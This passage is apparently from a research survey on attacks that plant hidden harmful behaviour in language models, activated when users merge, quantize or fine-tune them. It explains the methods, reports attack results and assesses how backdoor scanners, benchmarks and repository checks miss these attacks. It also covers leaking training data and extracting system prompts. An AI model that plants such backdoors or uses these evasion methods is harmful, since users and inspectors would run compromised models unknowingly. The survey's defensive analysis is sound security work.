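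But the experiment doesn't show that every recovered detail came from the victim. The researchers split each set of documents evenly between the victim and the attacker, so the attacker's model was trained on the other half of the same Enron emails. Those emails probably mention many of the same people and places. The attacker's model might fill in some blanks without the victim, and Guo and colleagues don't report how well it does alone. Some blanks are also easy to guess. The models did best on locations in two of the sets and on gender in the third, and a guess at gender is right about half the time.

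This overlap may also explain why PhiMM works in equal merges, which are outside the range Lu and colleagues found. Zaman and colleagues' results suggest that merging preserves what both models have learned, and here both had learned from the same kind of emails. The surrounding text also gives the merged model many more clues than a name alone would.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

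A second version of PhiMM aims to perform membership inference, which means working out whether a given text was in a model's training data. It doesn't recover any text, but the answer can be sensitive even when the attacker already has the text. For instance, if a clinic trained a model only on the notes of patients with a certain illness, learning that someone's note was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

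The usual methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data rely on the model giving higher probabilities to texts it was trained on than to new ones. One of them, LiRA, compares the probability the target model gives a text with the probability from a reference model that wasn't trained on it. The attacker therefore needs the target model's probabilities, which a chatbot's web page doesn't show. Guo and colleagues instead trained the attack model to state in words whether a text was in the training data, and tested whether this ability carried over to the merged model.

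They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random new one. Random guessing gives 50%. For a method that only answers yes or no, an AUC of 75% means it classifies 75% of texts correctly when half of them are training texts. The table gives the range over three sets of news and encyclopedia texts.

| Model | LiRA before merging (%) | Asking before merging (%) | Asking after merging (%) |
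|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75–78 | 50 | 74–80 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75–77 | 50–52 | 72–77 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74–76 | 50 | 61–63 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 74–77 | 40–60 | 56–59 |

For Llama and Gemma, the merge turns a useless question into one that works about as well as LiRA. But anyone who could see the model's probabilities could get the information before the merge. Asking the merged model beat the best earlier method in only two of the 12 cases, and in one of those by just 0.3 points. For membership inference, then, the merge mainly helps people who can see only the model's text.

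The Qwen figures before merging mean very little because, on two of the three sets, the unmerged model gave a usable answer for fewer than 50 of about 4,000 texts. This explains why the attack seemed to backfire in one case, where the AUC fell from 60.1% to 55.8%.

The abstract's two average increases, 3.9% for personal details and 17.4% for membership, probably don't measure the same thing, so the larger figure doesn't necessarily make membership the bigger problem. The membership figure is close to the average rise for the special instruction alone (17.3 points), while the personal details figure is much nearer to the rise for the best available method.

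### Refusing to tell and no longer knowing

Refusal training leaves the data in the model because its objective doesn't require removal. A model can satisfy the training by lowering the probability that it starts to answer, while the probability that it gets the details right once it has started stays high. DPO compares two whole answers, so the model only has to make the refusal much more likely than the disclosure.

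In *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, the refusal training showed each model the private data again, because the example of a bad answer contained the person's real address. Afterward, the models gave out almost no addresses, but a merge that was four fifths victim and one fifth attacker recovered most of the Enron ones. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that the refusals only hid the data, since a partner that lacked the addresses could not have restored them if the training had erased them.

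The choice of refusal training made no consistent difference. Models trained with KTO leaked less than models trained with DPO in every Enron merge, but leaked more in three of the five merges on LeakPII.

Deleting the records and retraining the model without them would solve the problem, because a merged model can't reproduce an address that none of its constituents was trained on. But the owner has to know which records are sensitive and pay for a new training run, since deleting a record from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it.

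Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. A method that destroys the memory would protect against a merge, because it would leave nothing for an attacker's model to bring out. A method that only makes the model avoid the answer would have the same weakness as refusal training. Both models would look equally safe when tested alone, but merging each with a compliant model and asking again could help tell them apart. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tried unlearning, or any other defense, against their attacks.

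Deletion protects against an attacker who plants the retrieval skill in a base model before the victim fine-tunes it, and against one who adds the skill later through a merge.

### A guarantee that survives merging

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single training example. During fine-tuning, the developer caps the influence of each example on the weights and adds random noise. The result is a mathematical guarantee. Let A be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. For every set S of possible outcomes,

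P(A(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without someone's address would produce it once in a million tries by chance. With ε = 4, a model trained on the address would produce it at most about 55 times in a million, plus δ, because e⁴ is about 55.

The guarantee also covers anything people later compute from the model without using the data again. A merge is such a computation, so the bound holds whatever model the attacker supplies to merge with. Refusal training has no comparable guarantee, because its effect depends on the exact weights that a merge changes.

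The protection applies to single examples, however, and one person's data may appear in many. If an address appears in ten training examples, the ε for that address is ten times as large. At ε = 40, the guarantee provides almost no protection. To protect people, a developer has to treat all of a person's examples as one unit.

Differential privacy also makes models less accurate and may make them harder to merge. In *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with differential privacy (ε = 4) on eight image tasks and eight language tasks.

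| Tasks | Separate private models (%) | Ordinary private models, merged (%) | Private models trained for merging, merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 79.7 | 46.0–57.5 | 49.7–62.1 |
| Language | 80.6 | 71.6–74.7 | 73.9–77.0 |

The ranges cover six merging algorithms. Merging eight models would lower accuracy somewhat even without privacy, so privacy doesn't explain all of the large drop for images. The comparison has no merges without privacy, so it can't separate the two effects. Liu, Wei and colleagues argue that the noise leaves each model at a point where small weight changes raise the loss sharply, and also pushes it farther from the shared base. Their method, which produced the last column, trains models to be less sensitive to small changes and to stay near the base. It recovers 1 to 5 points.

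They assume that no example appears in more than one model's training data. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) considers two models trained on the same data with different privacy levels. It proves that, under mild conditions, a merging method that uses only the weights can't in general keep the stricter model's guarantee unless it almost ignores the other model. A company that merges a private and a less private version of the same model therefore can't claim the stricter guarantee for the result.

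Merging for personalization, where models carry particular users' preferences, raises similar concerns. Kim, Shin and Kim found that existing methods had no explicit privacy mechanism and proposed one based on evolutionary algorithms (*Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging*, 2025).

Deletion and differential privacy don't protect a secret that was never in the training data. Developers often give a chatbot a hidden system prompt, which contains instructions that the model reads before each conversation. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues planted a weakness that makes the merged model repeat this prompt word for word when the attacker sends a certain command. The attack works without memorized data because the prompt is part of the model's input.

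## How do these attacks compare with those set off by quantization or fine-tuning?

In all three kinds of attack, someone publishes a model that behaves well, and a routine step by the user makes it misbehave. The attacks differ in how much anyone can know about that step in advance. Quantization follows a few public procedures that an inspector can also run. Fine-tuning depends on data that often only the user has, and merging depends on other people's models. Quantization attacks are therefore the easiest to test for, and sets of models designed to become harmful when merged are the hardest.

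### How rounding can bring back bad behavior

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of allowed values. If those values are evenly spaced, s apart, a weight w becomes s × round(w/s). With s = 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so many different full-precision models have the same quantized version.

An attacker can publish a harmless model that becomes harmful when its weights are rounded. Suppose the harm score is the sum of ten weights, and the model is harmful when the score exceeds 2.8.

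| Stage | Each weight | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker trains a harmful model | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| The attacker repairs it without leaving the rounding interval | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| The user rounds the repaired model | 0.30 | 3.0 |

This score is linear in the weights, so a weighted average of harmless models could never exceed the threshold. Rounding can push the score past it by moving all ten weights in the direction the attacker chose. Each weight moves by only 0.04, but the changes add up, and a language model has billions of weights.

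Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) proved in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two models can have the same quantized version and still behave differently at full precision. A safety test of the full-precision model therefore can't guarantee that the quantized version is safe.

The simpler quantizers used in practice divide the weights into blocks and set the spacing between rounded values in each block from its largest weight. The attacker has to leave that weight alone during the repair, because changing it would change the spacing and could make the other weights round differently.

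### From image classifiers to language models

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Qu-ANTI-zation* that an attacker could control how quantization changes an image classifier's behavior. They trained each network with one loss for good behavior at full precision and another for bad behavior after quantization. In three networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was 9–29% at full precision and 96–100% at 4 bits. Chance would give about 10%, so the backdoor was well hidden in two of the networks and partly visible in the third. In another attack, quantizing a network to 8 bits cut its accuracy from 93% to 10%, while a clean network of the same design lost no accuracy.

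Hong and colleagues also tested the backdoor in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model by sending updates to a server that combines them. With 5 malicious participants out of 100, the attack success rate of the 4-bit shared model rose from 20% to 81%. The hidden behavior entered the shared model when the server combined the updates, and quantization then activated it.

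In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues applied the quantization attack to language models, using a method other researchers had developed for image classifiers. They first train a harmful model and calculate the interval in which each weight can move without changing its rounded value. They then retrain the model to behave well, and whenever an update pushes a weight out of its interval, they move it back to the edge. Rounding the retrained model therefore gives the same weights as rounding the harmful one. Without the intervals, retraining also removed the harmful behavior from the quantized model.

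One of their attacks made models write insecure code. The table shows the percentage of code completions in which an automatic checker found no vulnerability.

| Model | Original (%) | Attacked, full precision (%) | Attacked, 8-bit (%) | Attacked, 4-bit NF4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
| StarCoder 3B | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| StarCoder 7B | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 16.1 |
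| Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 22.2 |

At full precision, three of the four attacked models look safer than the originals, which could attract users who care about security. The test covers only the four kinds of Python vulnerability that the attack targeted, so it doesn't measure how secure the models' code is in general. In a different attack, Gemma 2B mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of its answers at full precision and in 66–75% after quantization.

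The size of a model's weights affects how vulnerable it is. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder 1B, so its rounding intervals are almost twice as wide. This gives the attacker more room for the repair, and the gap in code security between the full-precision and quantized versions reached 80 points for Phi-2, compared with 56 for StarCoder 1B.

### The files that people download

The 2024 attack worked only on simple rounding methods. Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF files, through programs such as llama.cpp and ollama. The most popular GGUF methods, called k-quants, search for the spacing between rounded values that gives the smallest overall error in each block of weights. Changing one weight can alter the spacing and therefore how its neighbors round, so calculating exact intervals is impractical.

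Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that approximate intervals are enough. They let each weight move only between its original value and its quantized value, and they freeze the weights that most affect the spacing. This usually preserves the rounding. In one experiment, they attacked the refusals of four chat models. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests each model answered.

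| Model | Original (%) | Attacked, full precision (%) | Attacked, 4-bit GGUF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.7 | 14.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 93.7 |

Egashira and colleagues write that the rate rises above 90% after quantization, which is true of three of the four models. At full precision, the attacked Llama models are safer than the originals, so a reviewer who compared the two would see no cause for alarm.

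An attacker doesn't have to guess which k-quant a user will choose. Egashira and colleagues planted insecure coding in one Llama 3.1 8B model and tested it with nine k-quant types. All of the model's completions were secure at full precision, but only 11% to 44% were secure in the nine quantized versions. Other quantizers were harder to exploit. When the researchers aimed the same method at HQQ and GPTQ, a Qwen model meant to mention McDonald's after quantization did so in only about 1% of its answers, compared with 40% for GGUF.

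K-quants take more computing than simple rounding, so a third party often quantizes the model and uploads the result. A volunteer could therefore unknowingly activate an attack planted in a model and distribute the harmful version to people who never quantize anything. But that volunteer is also well placed to test the exact file that users will run.

### Quantization attacks in 2026

Recent work has extended quantization attacks to new kinds of models and reduced the need for exact intervals. Dardini and colleagues tampered with two translation models so that, once quantized, they would swap friend and enemy when translating military messages from English to Ukrainian. The researchers measured no swaps at full precision and a rate of up to 85% after quantization. They acknowledge that the regular wording of their synthetic messages may have made the swap easier to learn.

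An insider at a supplier may know exactly which quantizer a customer uses, while an outsider who publishes a model can only target the common ones. Whether an attack carried over from one quantizer to another depended on the quantizer's design and the type of model, as well as the number of bits. A model that tests clean in one 4-bit version may therefore still be malicious in another.

The attack in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) also plants harmful behavior and then removes it at full precision, but both stages use contrastive training, which pushes a model toward one kind of answer and away from another. Zhan and colleagues describe an earlier attack of theirs that plants a few unusually large weights instead of using intervals. These outliers make rounding much coarser. Suppose the spacing between rounded values is a seventh of the largest weight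 in a block. If that weight is 0.7, the spacing is 0.1. Raising it to 7 makes the spacing 1, and every weight in the block below 0.5 rounds to zero. Their later attack, which pruning and merging can also trigger, replaces the rounding errors with random noise during training.

### Noise as a defense, and its side effects

Adding a little random noise to the weights before rounding can stop an attack that relies on intervals. In the ten-weight example, the repaired weights of 0.26 are just above the boundary at 0.25. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 moves about 37% of them below the boundary, so they round to 0.2 instead of 0.3. The expected score after rounding is about 2.6, below the threshold.

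In the 2024 experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure completions from the 8-bit Phi-2 model from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss on a coding test. A tenth of that noise raised it only to 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model's coding. In the GGUF experiments, the best noise level for Llama 3.1 8B was a tenth of the best level for Qwen2.5 3B, and Egashira and colleagues had to try several levels to find the best one for each model.

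Hong and colleagues had less success removing their backdoor with noise. It survived random changes to the weights as large as those from quantization, perhaps because their training made a wider range of nearby weights harmful. Fine-tuning the whole network did remove it.

Neither adding noise nor fine-tuning is a safe defense for a model of unknown origin, because an attacker can train a model to misbehave in response to either change to its weights.

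### Fine-tuning as the trigger

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, built models that turn harmful when a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. They call the method FAB, for finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors. Its objective resembles the one for merging, with simulated fine-tuning in place of the merge:

L_ben(θ) + μ·L_mal(finetune(θ))

At each step of the attack, the researchers copy the model and briefly fine-tune the copy on a general set of instructions. They measure how far the copy is from the intended bad behavior, then apply the copy's correction directly to the original model's weights, because tracing it back through every simulated step would take too much computation. A benign loss keeps the original close to a clean model. Another loss trains the model to misbehave when random noise changes its weights, which helps the attack work with fine-tuning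 that the researchers didn't simulate.

Ordinary fine-tuning already weakens refusals, so the attack needs a comparison with a clean model that has had the same fine-tuning. For Llama 3.2 3B, the ASR on harmful requests was:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model (%) | Planted model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.1 | −1.3 |
| AlpacaGPT4 (general instructions) | 11.0 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
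| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 42.7 | 89.9 | 47.2 |
| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 24.2 | 94.7 | 70.5 |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 22.5 | 92.1 | 69.6 |

The planted model is slightly safer than the ordinary one before fine-tuning but far more harmful afterward on every dataset. Comparing the two models matters because, with programming data, nearly half of the planted model's 89.9% would have appeared without any attack.

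Fine-tuning activated the advertising attack less reliably. Gloaguen and colleagues planted an attack in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-2 that makes them mention McDonald's, but fine-tuning on AlpacaGPT4 barely activated it, with rates of 0.1% and 0.6%. The other three datasets gave 11–48% for Llama and 44–65% for Phi-2. AlpacaGPT4 trains a model to give ordinary answers to ordinary questions, which discourages it from inserting advertisements. It probably does much less to discourage answering harmful requests, which would explain why it activated the jailbreak.

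Knowing what data the user will fine-tune on doesn't seem to help the attacker. When the researchers simulated fine-tuning on medical questions, later fine-tuning on medical questions produced advertisements in only 2% of answers, compared with 40% when they simulated fine-tuning on general instructions. Across the four datasets they tried, the attack was weakest when the user's dataset matched the simulated one.

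### How much depends on the user's settings

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that FAB works with most realistic fine-tuning choices, but their own tests suggest that it works with fewer. They varied the fine-tuning settings for advertising in Llama 3.2 1B, with ranges covering the medical, programming and mathematics datasets.

| Change from the main experiment | Answers with the advertisement (%) |
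|---|---|
| None | 13–44 |
| Five times as many steps | 8–31 |
| Learning rate that rises gradually at the start | 1–19 |
| LoRA instead of changing all the weights | 0.2–9 |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.2–2 |
| One fifth of the learning rate | 0.3–5 |
| A simpler training algorithm (SGD) | 0.4 |

Even 4% is far above an ordinary model's rate, but LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune, removed most of the effect. These tests cover only advertising in a one-billion-parameter model, and the jailbreak may be less sensitive. Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters because the simulated fine-tuning takes so much computing power.

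The attack also makes the model less capable. The planted Llama 3.2 3B model scored 42.7% on the HumanEval coding test, compared with 56.7% for the original, and lost 12 points on school mathematics. An attacker can compensate by making the model good at something rare. Another planted model of the same size scored 48% on a benchmark for Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, compared with 42% for its ordinary counterpart. After medical fine-tuning, this planted model put the advertisement in 92% of its answers.

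Users can check for FAB without fine-tuning. The advertising model mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers as released, 0.4% at 8 bits and 91.8% at 4 bits. Adding enough random noise raised the rate to 99.1%. Many kinds of change evidently trigger this model's hidden behavior, much as they do in the broader attack by Zhan and colleagues. But a 4-bit test would miss the version that Zhan and colleagues trained only for merging.

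A secret trigger would also defeat the test. Gloaguen and colleagues made a version that mentions McDonald's only after fine-tuning and only when the prompt contains a certain keyword. After fine-tuning, the rate of mentions was 40–68% with the keyword and at most 0.4% without it. A user who fine-tuned this model and tested it on ordinary questions would find nothing wrong.

### A base model that gives away the user's data

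An attacker can also prepare a model to reveal private data that someone else later adds by fine-tuning. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider who trains a base model to repeat queries from its training data when it receives a special instruction. A company then fine-tunes the model on its own examples and puts it online. The provider sends the instruction and receives queries from the company's examples, without seeing the fine-tuned model's weights.

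The instruction asks for a query that begins with a given word, such as "What". The provider can guess common opening words from public datasets, and the model learns to decline when it has seen no query with that opening. Under realistic conditions, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries exactly. When the attacker knew the opening words in advance, it recovered up to 94.9%.

Ordinary models leak much less than planted ones. On a dataset of general instructions, Zhang and colleagues scored how closely the models' answers matched real queries, on a scale up to 100. The four ordinary models averaged 12–19, and the planted ones averaged 25–49. Over 99% of the company's queries were absent from the provider's training data, so most of what the planted models revealed came from the company's own fine-tuning.

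The attack resembles PhiMM, which adds a retrieval skill to a model through a merge, except that here the model gets the skill before the data. The released model already repeats the provider's own training queries when it receives the instruction, so it isn't dormant in the way a FAB model is. But it can't reveal the company's data until the company adds it, so no test of the released model could show that leak.

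Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to several fine-tuning tools that, by default, train a model to predict users' queries as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should therefore remove much of the memorization that the attack needs. As defenses, the researchers tried checking whether a model was suspiciously good at producing training data when asked in plain words, fine-tuning for longer, and differential privacy. None stopped the attack without making the model much less useful.

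### The three kinds of attack side by side

| | Quantization | Fine-tuning | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Rounds the weights to save memory | Trains the model further on chosen data | Combines the model with others |
| How predictable the step is | Very: a few public methods, most of which need only the model | Least: data and settings vary widely | Partly: the methods are public, but partners and coefficients vary |
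| Planted files needed | One | One | One, or a whole set |
| What the attacker must guess | Which quantizer the user will choose | Whether the data and settings will activate the behavior | The coefficients and method, and for a set, whether users will merge all of it |
| Whether an inspector can reproduce the step beforehand | Yes, often exactly | Only roughly, with substitute data | Yes for a known merge, but not for every possible one |
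| Strength of the evidence | Strongest: several groups since 2021, with image, translation and language models | Weakest for dormant behavior: mainly FAB, on models up to 3B. Data theft worked on models up to 32B | Good that it can happen, from several groups, but weaker that users would create the right merge |

The evidence is strongest for quantization because the attacker can guarantee the result for simple rounding and the experiments match what people do with models. Someone who downloads a model and rounds it with a standard tool meets every condition of the attack. FAB depends on suitable fine-tuning settings, and a coordinated set of models works only if a user merges all of them.

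### Which is easiest to test for?

A quantization attack is the easiest to test for because the inspector can usually produce the same file the user will run. If both apply the same simple rounding method to the same model, they get the same weights. Each quantizer needs its own test, so covering the nine k-quants takes only nine tests. Methods such as GPTQ are harder to test because the result also depends on sample text that the user supplies.

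The single planted model of Zhan and colleagues may be almost as easy to check for, although it is a merging attack. It hardly matters which model it is merged with, so an inspector could merge a suspicious model with any ordinary fine-tune of the same base and test the result. Finding a backdoor would still require the trigger.

Fine-tuning attacks are harder for a repository to test for, because it can't know what data each user will choose. Users are better placed to catch them, because the bad behavior in FAB models appears within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even a clean model can lose many of its refusals during fine-tuning, so users have good reason to repeat safety tests anyway. A user who measures only the new skill will miss both problems.

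Coordinated sets are the hardest to detect. A trial merge with an ordinary model doesn't expose a colluding adapter, so the inspector needs the matching part, which the attacker may not have uploaded yet. A MergeBackdoor set is even harder to detect because the inspector also has to find the trigger.

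## Why does checking each model separately miss the harm?

Merge-activated harm depends on the weights of every model in the merge, but a check on one constituent examines only that constituent's weights. Checking models separately therefore doesn't protect against a set that becomes faulty only in combination. It is good protection against inherited harm, where one model already has the fault, and Wang and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as the standard precaution against a bad constituent.

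Even unlimited testing of one model's behavior can't show whether it is safe to merge. In the two-weight network, where harm means that the product of the weights exceeds 0.5, models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 0) both output zero for every input. No test of their outputs can distinguish them. But merging each equally with (0, 2) gives a product of 1 for the first, which is harmful, and 0 for the second, which is not.

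An inspector can tell the two models apart by reading their weights, but whether a merge is harmful still depends on the partner. The (2, 0) model is harmless when merged with (0.2, 0), for example. Rejecting every model that turns harmful with some harmless partner would rule out almost everything. Even (0.1, 0) would be rejected, because an equal merge with (0, 21), which scores 0 alone, has weights (0.05, 10.5) and scores 0.525. Nobody is likely to merge with such an extreme model, so the inspector has to judge which partners are realistic, and the model's file doesn't contain that information.

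### What the usual checks look for

Malware scanners such as Picklescan look for code hidden in model files, because some older file formats can run it as soon as a user loads the model. The attacks in this literature need no hidden code. They consist of ordinary numbers stored as the model's weights, so even a perfect malware scanner would miss them.

Benchmarks measure how a model answers a fixed set of questions. A well-made malicious model answers them normally and can even look like a good choice for merging. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues measured how well models followed instructions before merging. A clean fine-tuned model scored 226% of the base model's result, and their four malicious models scored between 221% and 234%. A backdoored model made with LoBAM, an older method, scored only 71%, so a skills test would have raised doubts about it.

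Backdoor scanners try to reconstruct the attacker's trigger or the response it produces. For an image classifier, a scanner can search for the smallest pattern that makes the model give many pictures the same label. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. BAIT, a scanner for language models, uses the model's word probabilities to reconstruct candidate responses and scores each one. In a merge-activated backdoor, the trigger has no effect on the constituent model before merging, so there is no working trigger to reconstruct.

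Scanners can also miss a working backdoor. The scanner BAIT gave the planted response in *RogueMerge* a score of 0.38, below its detection threshold of 0.85. A second scanner, GenLLMGuard, didn't include the trigger among its top 20 candidates. Zhang and colleagues think BAIT failed because training the backdoor under many simulated merges weakened the signal in the word probabilities.

Many other detectors are also unreliable against conventional backdoors. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean examples, and found that they failed on most of the pre-trained ones. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, caution that detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks may be less accurate on backdoors in real use. A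 clean scan is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is safe, even when the threat is a single backdoored model.

The remaining checks look for unusual weights or unusual activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs. They have a better chance in principle, because an attacker has to change something in the file. But every fine-tuned model differs from its base, so it is hard to know which differences are unusual. Zhang and colleagues measured the average distance in direction between each task vector and the others in the merge. Harmless task vectors had distances of 0.9625 to 0.9798, and the jailbreak attack's was within that range, near the low end, at 0.9634. The researchers also sorted the task vectors into malicious and harmless groups and found that the separation between the groups was 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means that they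 overlap.

The size of the changes is no more reliable a warning sign. When Zhang and colleagues capped the size of the task vectors, the tightest cap eliminated their backdoor but lowered the success rate of system prompt extraction only from 78% to 66%. The extraction attack evidently doesn't need large changes, so an inspector looking for large changes could easily miss it.

### The detector tests on MergeBackdoor

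MergeBackdoor is the most direct test of whether detectors can find malicious behavior that merging activates. Wang and colleagues ran existing backdoor detectors on its models before and after merging. They report that even "the most knowledgeable detectors" failed to identify anomalies in the models before merging. In their slides, they say a little more cautiously that existing methods don't find the anomalies effectively.

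Detectors that judge a model by its outputs miss the harm because of how the constituents were trained. Such a detector could at most know the exact trigger and the attacker's label, but even with the trigger, the constituents' attack success rate (ASR) was no better than chance. More computing power or a cleverer search for triggers therefore wouldn't help.

The result is less conclusive for detectors that examine weights or activations. The constituents' weights do differ from those of normally trained models, because training adjusted them to produce the backdoor in the merge. No theorem rules out a method that recognizes this difference. The detectors that Wang and colleagues tried were designed for backdoors that already work in the model being checked. Their experiment shows that such detectors don't transfer to this problem, but a later tool could do better. In the notes accompanying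 their code, they recommend checking the merged model.

### What a single file can still give away

Several of the attacks leave evidence that an inspector could find in a single model before merging. The models that Li and colleagues altered with TrojanMerge often answered more harmful requests than the originals and lost general knowledge. Other altered models misbehave when asked certain questions, or after a change that an inspector can make without knowing which model they will be merged with.

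| Planted model | Evidence available before merging | What an inspector would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| MergeBackdoor constituent | None in its outputs, even with the trigger | Find a telltale pattern in the weights or activations |
| Colluding adapter | Refuses normally, but harmful answers become slightly more likely | Measure probabilities as well as answers |
| TrojanMerge constituent | Usually less safe and less knowledgeable than the original | Test the original model too |
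| Single planted model from ETH Zurich | Often misbehaves after 4-bit quantization | Test a quantized copy |
| Merger-as-a-Stealer attack model | Complies with requests for private data | Ask it for private data |
| RogueMerge model without a trigger | Complies with the attacker's type of prompt | Try that type of prompt |
| RogueMerge model with a trigger | Misbehaves only when the trigger is present | Find the trigger |

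Only the MergeBackdoor constituents show no sign of the attack in their outputs. Inspectors miss most of the others because they don't run a test that is already possible. For example, a repository that compared each upload with its base model on harmful requests would have good reason to question three of the six TrojanMerge constituents, because their attack success rates rose by more than 20 points.

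An inspector who measured probabilities might notice that the adapters in *Colluding LoRA* make harmful answers more likely, but harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect. A limit on that increase strict enough to catch the adapters might also reject many harmless models, and nobody has measured how many.

Attackers can also adapt to better tests. Zhang and colleagues concede that direct probing exposes their attacks that have no trigger, so they also trained versions that misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret word. Before merging, the planted models' ASR on prompts without that word was within about 2 points of a clean model's. The attacks still worked on merged models when the prompt included the word, with ASR differing by no more than about 4 points from that of the attacks with no trigger.

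This addition makes the harm much harder to find, but the harm isn't merge-activated, because the trigger already works in the planted model. A good enough scanner could still find the trigger there.

### The cost of testing combinations

A repository could try testing merges before its users make them. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n models, so 100 models give 4,950 pairs. The table shows how quickly the work grows if making and testing one merge takes ten minutes on one machine.

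| Models in each merge | Combinations of 100 candidates | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate tests) | 100 | 17 hours |
| 2 | 4,950 | 34 days |
| 3 | 161,700 | 3 years |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 75 years |

A company with 100 machines could test every pair once in a working day. But the table covers only one merging method and one set of coefficients, and either can determine whether an attack appears. Trying four methods and five ways of dividing the weight between the two models would raise the number of tests from 4,950 to 99,000, which would take one machine almost two years. Testing every group of four with the same number of settings would take it about 1,500 years.

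One hundred candidates is also a modest number. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (2024) counted 262 BERT-base models and 74 LLaMA-7B models on Hugging Face trained on SST-2, a single dataset of film reviews. The BERT models form 34,191 pairs, and the LLaMA models form 2,701. Models trained for other tasks on the same base would add many more. Each new upload also has to be tested with every existing model on that base, so if 10,000 models share a base, the next one adds 10,000 pairs.

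Merging all 100 candidates at once and testing the result wouldn't work as a shortcut. In the two-weight network, a plain average of the two planted models and 98 models at (0, 0) scores only 4/100², or 0.0004, far below the threshold. With Task Arithmetic's usual coefficient of 0.3, adding 100 real task vectors would probably ruin the model, which would also hide the attack.

A trigger further multiplies the number of tests. If it is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000, an inspector who tries every word needs 50,000 tests for each merge. A three-word trigger has 125 trillion possibilities. Scanners are designed to avoid this kind of search, but they still have to look for a trigger in every merge they examine.

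Most of these combinations will never be used. A user who has chosen the models, the method and the coefficients needs to test only one merge. The number of combinations is a problem for a repository that wants to approve models in advance for any use. The repository could reduce the work by testing popular combinations first, but an attacker could then avoid those combinations or delay uploading the second model of a pair.

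### What repositories and security guides ask for

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and puts a warning on those it considers unsafe, but users can still download and load them, according to the software security company Checkmarx. Checkmarx recommends Safetensors, a format designed to store weights without executable code. That is sensible protection against malware, but harmful weights work just as well in a Safetensors file.

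Repositories also miss much simpler problems than a model that is unsafe to merge. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) reports that some public LoRA adapters didn't match the stated version of the base model, and others barely changed the weights. Including these adapters inflated the measured interference between merged skills by about 10 percentage points. The paper proposes checking for both problems before a merge. This would catch honest mistakes, but a planted adapter that was made for the right base model and had a real skill would pass.

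OWASP, a nonprofit, publishes a widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry on that list, warns that merging "can be exploited to bypass reviews" and describes a scenario in which a supplier's compromised adapter ends up in a merged model. It adds that inspecting a model file without running it gives little assurance, and that an attacker can fine-tune a model to score well on safety benchmarks while keeping hidden triggers.

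The recommendations are less specific than the warning. OWASP advises users to vet suppliers, attack-test third-party models when choosing them, keep a signed inventory of components and monitor environments where people develop models together. None of the ten recommendations is to test the merged model. The advice to test a model for its planned use could include testing the merged model, but a reader could follow it by testing only the constituent models.

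File signatures and hashes, which OWASP also recommends, can show that a user received exactly what the publisher uploaded. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. These checks don't catch this kind of attack, because the publisher is the attacker and the unaltered file is already part of the attack. An inventory is more useful because it records which models went into a merge, so investigators can test them together later.

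OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on August 3 and linked its risks to other security frameworks, including those of NIST, the US standards agency. Supply-chain risk fell from third place to fourth, according to the security company Invicti, and the category now includes failures of trust in the files themselves. Because the category covers far more than merging, its rank is weak evidence of how often merges cause harm.

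### Has anyone done this outside research?

All publicly recorded cases of merge-activated behavior come from researchers who built the models to study the problem.

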